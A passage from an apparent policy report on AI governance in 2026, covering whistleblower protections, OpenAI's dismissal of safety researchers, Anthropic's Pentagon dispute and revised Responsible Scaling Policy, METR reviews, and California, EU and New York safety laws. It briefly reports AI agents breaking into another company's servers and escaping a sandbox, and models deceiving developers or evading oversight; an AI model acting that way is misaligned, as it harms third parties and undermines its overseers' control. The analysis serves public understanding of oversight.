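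But SB 53 covers few people and few dangers. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 wouldn't protect an engineer on a chatbot's product team who reported that the chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to depend on it. The engineer has no responsibility for critical safety incidents, and the danger isn't a catastrophic risk. If the engineer instead reported that the company was ignoring its published safety framework, California's general whistleblower statute would probably apply, because SB 53 made that illegal.

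The European directive protects a much wider group and sometimes allows them to go to the press, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. But it works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it probably does little for a researcher in San Francisco. The federal bill would fill most of the gaps in California's law. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

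### Reporting channels inside the companies

SB 53 also sets minimum standards for the largest developers' internal reporting channels. These developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, send the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and inform the company's officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person. The quarterly report to directors may be the most useful of these requirements, because it gives the board bad news that managers have not selected, provided whoever compiles it is honest.

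OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and it published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a group of senators sent it questions. OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and offer whistleblowers a channel, and the senators asked, "Does OpenAI itself follow these practices?" Senator Schatz's office published their letter.

Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff anonymously report suspected violations of the policy to the official in charge of it. Anthropic had also banned criticism of the company in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce those bans against anyone raising safety concerns. Google and Meta have also promised staff some protection from retaliation.

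A reporting channel helps only if someone acts on the reports. If New Mexico is right that xAI's leaders ignored their staff's warnings about Grok, an anonymous hotline would have made no difference.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). The same week, a researcher quit OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* also reports that OpenAI had dismissed a top safety executive who opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

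Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited them when he promised a bill to pause AI development.

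Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Under OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024, he would probably have had to choose between keeping those shares and calling the company irresponsible, so the change of policy seems to have made a practical difference.

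He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had seen the work up close, but he was making a forecast, not an accusation of misconduct. Whistleblower law offers little to someone in that position because there is no incident to investigate.

Anthropic's reaction was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but published a plan to keep building. Staff at Anthropic can evidently say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, which is a good sign for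 its safety culture but weaker evidence that the company will change course in response.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, and on 9 October it said that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

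Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak verbally, not in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job.

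Balesni was working on how to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still check what a model is doing and why. The researchers say that he coordinated this work with executives and board members and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang, a programme manager, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She said that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

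The three set out their case on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest model was harder to monitor. They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their warning that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

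An OpenAI spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their work on safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with their recommendations on auditors and monitoring. But it did not tell reporters which policies the three had broken, or explain how it protects staff who raise concerns.

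Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may be withholding details of real misconduct by the people it dismissed, partly to protect their privacy, and employees rarely describe their dismissals as fair. But the researchers gave specific accounts that OpenAI could have contradicted, and it answered only in general terms. OpenAI's policies may also have been unclear. According to the letter, the rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, an honest employee could easily have broken one.

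SB 53 might help Korbak and Balesni less than one would expect. They were probably covered employees, and the law protects what they told managers about a catastrophic risk. But its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, even one the company hired. A simple amendment could add them. Developers could also solve much of the problem by giving each employee who works with an evaluator a written statement of what they may share.

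On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Reporting inside the company or speaking out

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of how a model evades its safeguards could help criminals copy the method, and details of how a company trained a model could help a less careful competitor catch up. Researchers will also write less frankly about a model's faults if they expect newspapers to publish their messages. In defending the dismissals, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

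Internal reporting avoids these drawbacks. It can also work faster, because a manager or director can delay a release the same day, whereas a journalist may need weeks to check a story. An employee who is wrong about a danger does little harm by raising it internally, and a colleague may be able to explain the mistake.

The weakness of internal reporting is that the people who receive the report may have created the problem or may benefit from ignoring it. Aschenbrenner wrote to board members and says he lost his job because of it. Internal complaints also did not get OpenAI's exit terms removed quickly. Staff had noticed the problem about a month before Piper's article, but the company abandoned the terms within a week after the article was published.

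Public disclosure worked so well in that case because the secret was a contract, which readers could judge for themselves and which helped nobody build a weapon. A warning about a model's abilities is much harder for the public to assess, and the most convincing evidence is often what a company has the best reason to protect. Employees with that kind of evidence should usually raise it internally first, then go to a regulator if nothing happens. The regulator can demand the documents without publishing them, though it needs staff who can understand them.

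However, confidentiality is a poor reason to stop employees from giving their opinions. Coxon revealed no trade secrets when he said that two companies were being irresponsible, and a researcher would reveal none by saying only that a safety team had asked for more time and not received it.

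## Anthropic in 2026: a refused contract term and a loosened safety policy

On 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The same day, Anthropic published a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Two days later it refused Hegseth's demand. No public evidence connects the two decisions, but they give very different impressions of how much Anthropic will give up for its principles.

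### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Military and intelligence staff used Claude for analysis, planning and cyber operations, some of it on classified networks. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. That language contradicted Anthropic's terms, which excluded two uses.

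One was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the population. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out such surveillance.

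The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to using today's models in them because he considered the models too unreliable. Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

These limits were much narrower than the weapons pledge Google made in 2018. Anthropic supports partly autonomous weapons and lawful foreign intelligence work, and it repeated in March that operational decisions belong to the military.

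Hegseth's demand implies that the law, not suppliers, should set the limits on military AI. That principle is sensible in a democracy, since nobody elected Amodei, but the law sets few such limits. Some of the existing restrictions are the Pentagon's own policies, which it could change, according to ASIS. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had written rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

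### The supply-chain designation and the courts

The government had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation Amodei said it had never before applied to an American company. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei noted that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

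President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

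Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one.

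The majority accepted the Pentagon's main argument that whoever trains a model can change what it will do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reason to fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block military work that the department thought the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The fear has some basis, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the customer might find out only when it needed the model most. But Anthropic had openly stated its limits in advance, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. It had also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to keep Claude running until one took over.

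On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

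### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, about 0.15% of the $131 billion the company had on hand before its stock market listing in November. According to Amodei, Anthropic had already given up more, several hundred million dollars, by refusing to sell to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The designation was a much bigger risk. Many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and one that had to keep Claude out of that work might have dropped it everywhere to avoid running two systems. There is no public count of how many did. The listing suggests that the damage was manageable, but Anthropic could not have known this in February, and Amodei described the government's threats in the same statement in which he refused.

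The Pentagon still got AI on broader terms after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon may now depend on suppliers who are less inclined to object, and all three have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

### The promise to pause, before and after

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which catastrophic risks the company tests for and what it will do at certain thresholds. The first version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. ASL-3, for instance, includes filters to block help with biological weapons and security to stop most criminals from stealing the model.

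Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February, and the company revised the text four more times by July.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| When training must stop | When a model in training is as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | When Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, and its own safeguards fall short |
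| Other cases | No separate rule | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| If safeguards for a finished model are inadequate | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it | Disclose the gap and explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| If a competitor is careless | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | The main commitments to delay do not apply |
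| If AI can greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious security research and full records of AI development; security against states is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Anthropic's default is now to continue even if it can't meet its own standard. Under its old promise, the default was to stop, although a footnote about competitors allowed an exception that Anthropic would have had to invoke publicly.

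The new conditions for a delay are also hard to meet. Anthropic must have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety. In the most likely situation, several developers are close together in capability and at least one is careless, so neither condition is met. Anthropic then promises only to think seriously about pausing, and it did not add that promise until April, after the new policy had taken effect.

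### Anthropic's reasons and what it added

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but these results were not enough to show that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

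Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

In return for weakening the promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and the most dangerous of its internal ones. Outsiders must review a report if it covers models that can greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other developers create the risk anyway, its board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a rare direct vote, though the board could delete the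 rule after consulting them, without needing their approval.

The reports have been more informative than some sceptics expected. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted being wrong about them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. For example, the August report disclosed that the filters for dangerous chemical and biological requests had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary focused on cybersecurity, adds that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

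In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

That is a good argument for telling people that a promise has become unrealistic, but it is also an admission that the promise was weaker than it looked. Anthropic kept it while the safeguards were manageable, and says it met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have forced it to stop.

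### The research threshold, February to November 2026

The new policy soon faced a test over AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic treats as especially dangerous because it could bring every other risk much sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways the threshold can be met. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. The second is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

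Anthropic had rewritten this definition in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that steady overall progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress. This is defensible, but it is uncomfortable for a developer to redefine a threshold while approaching it.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, checked Anthropic's reasoning several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared to revise the report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

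METR's most important findings came on 5 November, after it had received much more access than before, including a private version of the August report. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but found a factor above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. On the ninefold baseline, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

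The public statement was therefore accurate but misleading. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said "roughly two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast the company's AI R&D was progressing by the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help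 other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent the public from checking most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

In the same week, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted material. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

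Meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, but Anthropic would have to delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also applied. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, roughly a thousandfold improvement in a year, and required at least ASL-4 security once it was met. Anthropic would then have had to protect its models against state-level thieves, stop, or publicly invoke the exception for careless competitors.

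### Why a company may not restrain itself alone

Suppose two developers are about to train dangerous models, and each would prefer that both pause. The table shows how one developer ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other developer ranks them the same way.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4: both have time to make their models safe | 1: it loses its influence and the danger remains |
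| It continues | 3: it wins the race but takes a serious risk | 2: both take the risk, but it stays competitive |

If the developer knew the other would pause, it would pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If it expected the other to continue, it would also continue, because 2 is better than 1. Let *p* be the chance that the other pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above one half. Pausing is harder to justify with more competitors. If there are five, each independently 80% likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is only about 33%.

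Two developers who both want restraint can therefore both continue because neither trusts the other enough. They need a credible way to show each other that they have stopped. If a developer instead cares most about winning, the 4 and the 3 change places, and continuing is better whatever the other does. Reassurance would not help then, but an enforceable rule would. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of developer apart, because in a close race both continue and both say they would prefer to stop.

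A company can pause for a few weeks without losing its place, as OpenAI did in 2026, and can resume if nobody follows. The table simplifies this into a single, all-or-nothing choice. The low value of pausing alone also depends on the developer's belief that it is more careful than its competitors. Anthropic may be right about this, but every developer has a reason to believe the same about itself.

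### Joint limits and the antitrust suit

Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

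Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. His objections matter because an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Neither proposal is binding so far.

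Competition law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money, and an agreement to delay better models could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

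Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, though it might not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A company runs less antitrust risk if it publishes its own conditions for a delay and acts on them alone, as Anthropic's policy allows. A statute that imposes the same limit on every company would be safest, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

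### Five tests of a real commitment

A company's promise deserves more trust if no law requires it, if the company must give something up to keep it, if outsiders could recognise a breach, if the company would struggle to withdraw the promise, and if someone independent can check whether the company is keeping it.

| Test | Refusing the contract term | Old promise to pause | New safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
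| Not required by law | Yes; the government demanded the opposite | Yes | Mostly; California requires a published framework, but with less detail |
| Costly | Yes; a lost contract and a blacklisting | Potentially very, but Anthropic never had to stop | Moderately; it brings embarrassing disclosures but rarely a delay |
| Specific | Mostly; "mass" surveillance has no exact boundary | Yes for ASL-3, much less for higher levels | Yes for the reports, less so for the safeguards |
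| Hard to reverse | No, except for the embarrassment | No; the board replaced it | No; four revisions in less than five months |
| Checked by outsiders | Partly; court records confirm the refusal, but the public cannot see classified use | Partly, through a yearly review of procedure | Partly; METR saw private evidence but could not publish most of it |

The refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, mainly because it hurt the company. Refusing may also have attracted customers and researchers who distrust the Pentagon, and it protected Anthropic from blame if an unreliable weapon killed the wrong people. But these benefits were uncertain in February, whereas the government had spelled out its threats. Self-interest might explain part of the decision, but a company that cared only about money probably wouldn't have taken that risk.

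The new safety policy is easier to explain by self-interest, because it removed a possible obstacle to new models about nine months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But Anthropic would have made the same change if it sincerely believed that pausing alone would only help careless competitors, so the change is poor evidence of its motive.

Anthropic also reasoned differently in the two cases. It refused to sign the Pentagon contract even though OpenAI, xAI and Google were all prepared to supply the military. If a competitor's willingness to go ahead justifies continuing to train models, it would seem to justify signing that contract too. The best defence is that losing a contract costs a company some money, while a long pause could lose it its place among the leading developers. That distinction is reasonable, but it suggests that Anthropic will act alone if it can bear the loss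 and will wait for others rather than risk its position.

The weakness common to all three columns is that Anthropic can easily change its mind. For the safety policy, the board could take the simple step of requiring the trust's consent, and perhaps a month's public notice, before Anthropic weakens any commitment to delay. At present, Anthropic need only consult the trustees and may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect.

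## Safety promises that became law: California and the European Union

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law had ever required it. But by February 2026, California required Anthropic and its largest competitors to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has similar rules. Neither sets how safe a model has to be. As a result, much of what these governments can enforce is what each company chose to write into its framework.

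### From pledge to statute

Companies created safety frameworks before any government asked for them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish their own. A developer that broke this promise risked bad publicity but no penalty, and xAI faced none when it published its framework months late.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned expert advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would use their own expertise to manage risks and disclose enough for others to check. The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

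*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across the states the strictest bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. SB 53 therefore required little that was new to the leading developers. The main change was that a developer would now break the law if it stopped publishing a framework or ignored the one it had.

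### What California requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is 100 million billion billion calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue "in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. A startup below that revenue threshold would only have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, and the section on penalties doesn't mention these smaller developers.

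A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
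- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" this document. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore legally weaken a promise, as long as it publishes its reasons and complies with the new version.

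With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role outsiders played. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their framework. A company could break this rule with a literally true statement that leaves the wrong impression, but statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

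Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a model theft that leads to someone's death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

This definition left a gap that became obvious when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

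The point about evaluations is less certain than the others. The statute excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would subvert OpenAI's own controls. A regulator would still have to prove that the models had deceived OpenAI. It would be much simpler to require a report whenever a model gets into somebody else's computers without permission.

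The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a trivial sum for OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 begin to address this by setting criteria for independent verification organisations and creating a register of AI auditors, though the register need not exist until 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

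### What the European code asks of management

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A model falls in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

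Its eighth commitment, on how the company is run, has three parts. First, the company must decide who is responsible for what. Some managers own the risks, others support and monitor them, somebody provides assurance that the process works, and the board or a similar body oversees everything. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the results of the assurance work must go to that body. This duty is more explicit than the one directors have in Delaware, where courts leave the design of an oversight system to the board.

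The company must then give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no amounts, so it would not have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

The third part is a "healthy risk culture", for which the code gives fairly concrete examples. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and their incentives don't reward excessive risk-taking. They say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and someone acts on the concerns they raise. A company does not have to meet every example, but a regulator could ask for the survey results, which would be better evidence than the company's own description of its culture.

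OpenAI's response shows how a company can satisfy the part about responsibility without changing much. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with both SB 53 and the European code, assigns oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary. The parent company can presumably replace that board's directors, who might be able to keep a model out of Europe but seem unlikely to stop a release in San Francisco. OpenAI also presents material changes to the framework to its Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release.

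OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

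The Commission enforces the Act, not the code. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, whereas Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the AI Office by other means. The Act does not mention risk culture, so Meta could argue that it has no duty to address it, but it must still show that it manages its risks adequately.

### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Its sponsors originally wanted to require outside evaluation, but CSIS notes that the requirement met fierce opposition and is missing from the signed text. SB 53 lost a similar clause before it passed. Illinois lawmakers kept an outside evaluation requirement in a bill they approved in 2026.

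| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for most duties | None | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
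| Start | January 2026 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |

No federal law imposes comparable duties. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but in return would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. It might be reasonable to give up SB 53 in exchange for a federal power to stop a release, since California has no such power.

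Meanwhile, the White House has returned to voluntary promises. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI and other developers accepted a nonbinding framework that calls for more internal oversight and independent auditing. An OpenAI executive said the companies still had to make the commitments "more specific" (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

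### The Midas Project's complaint

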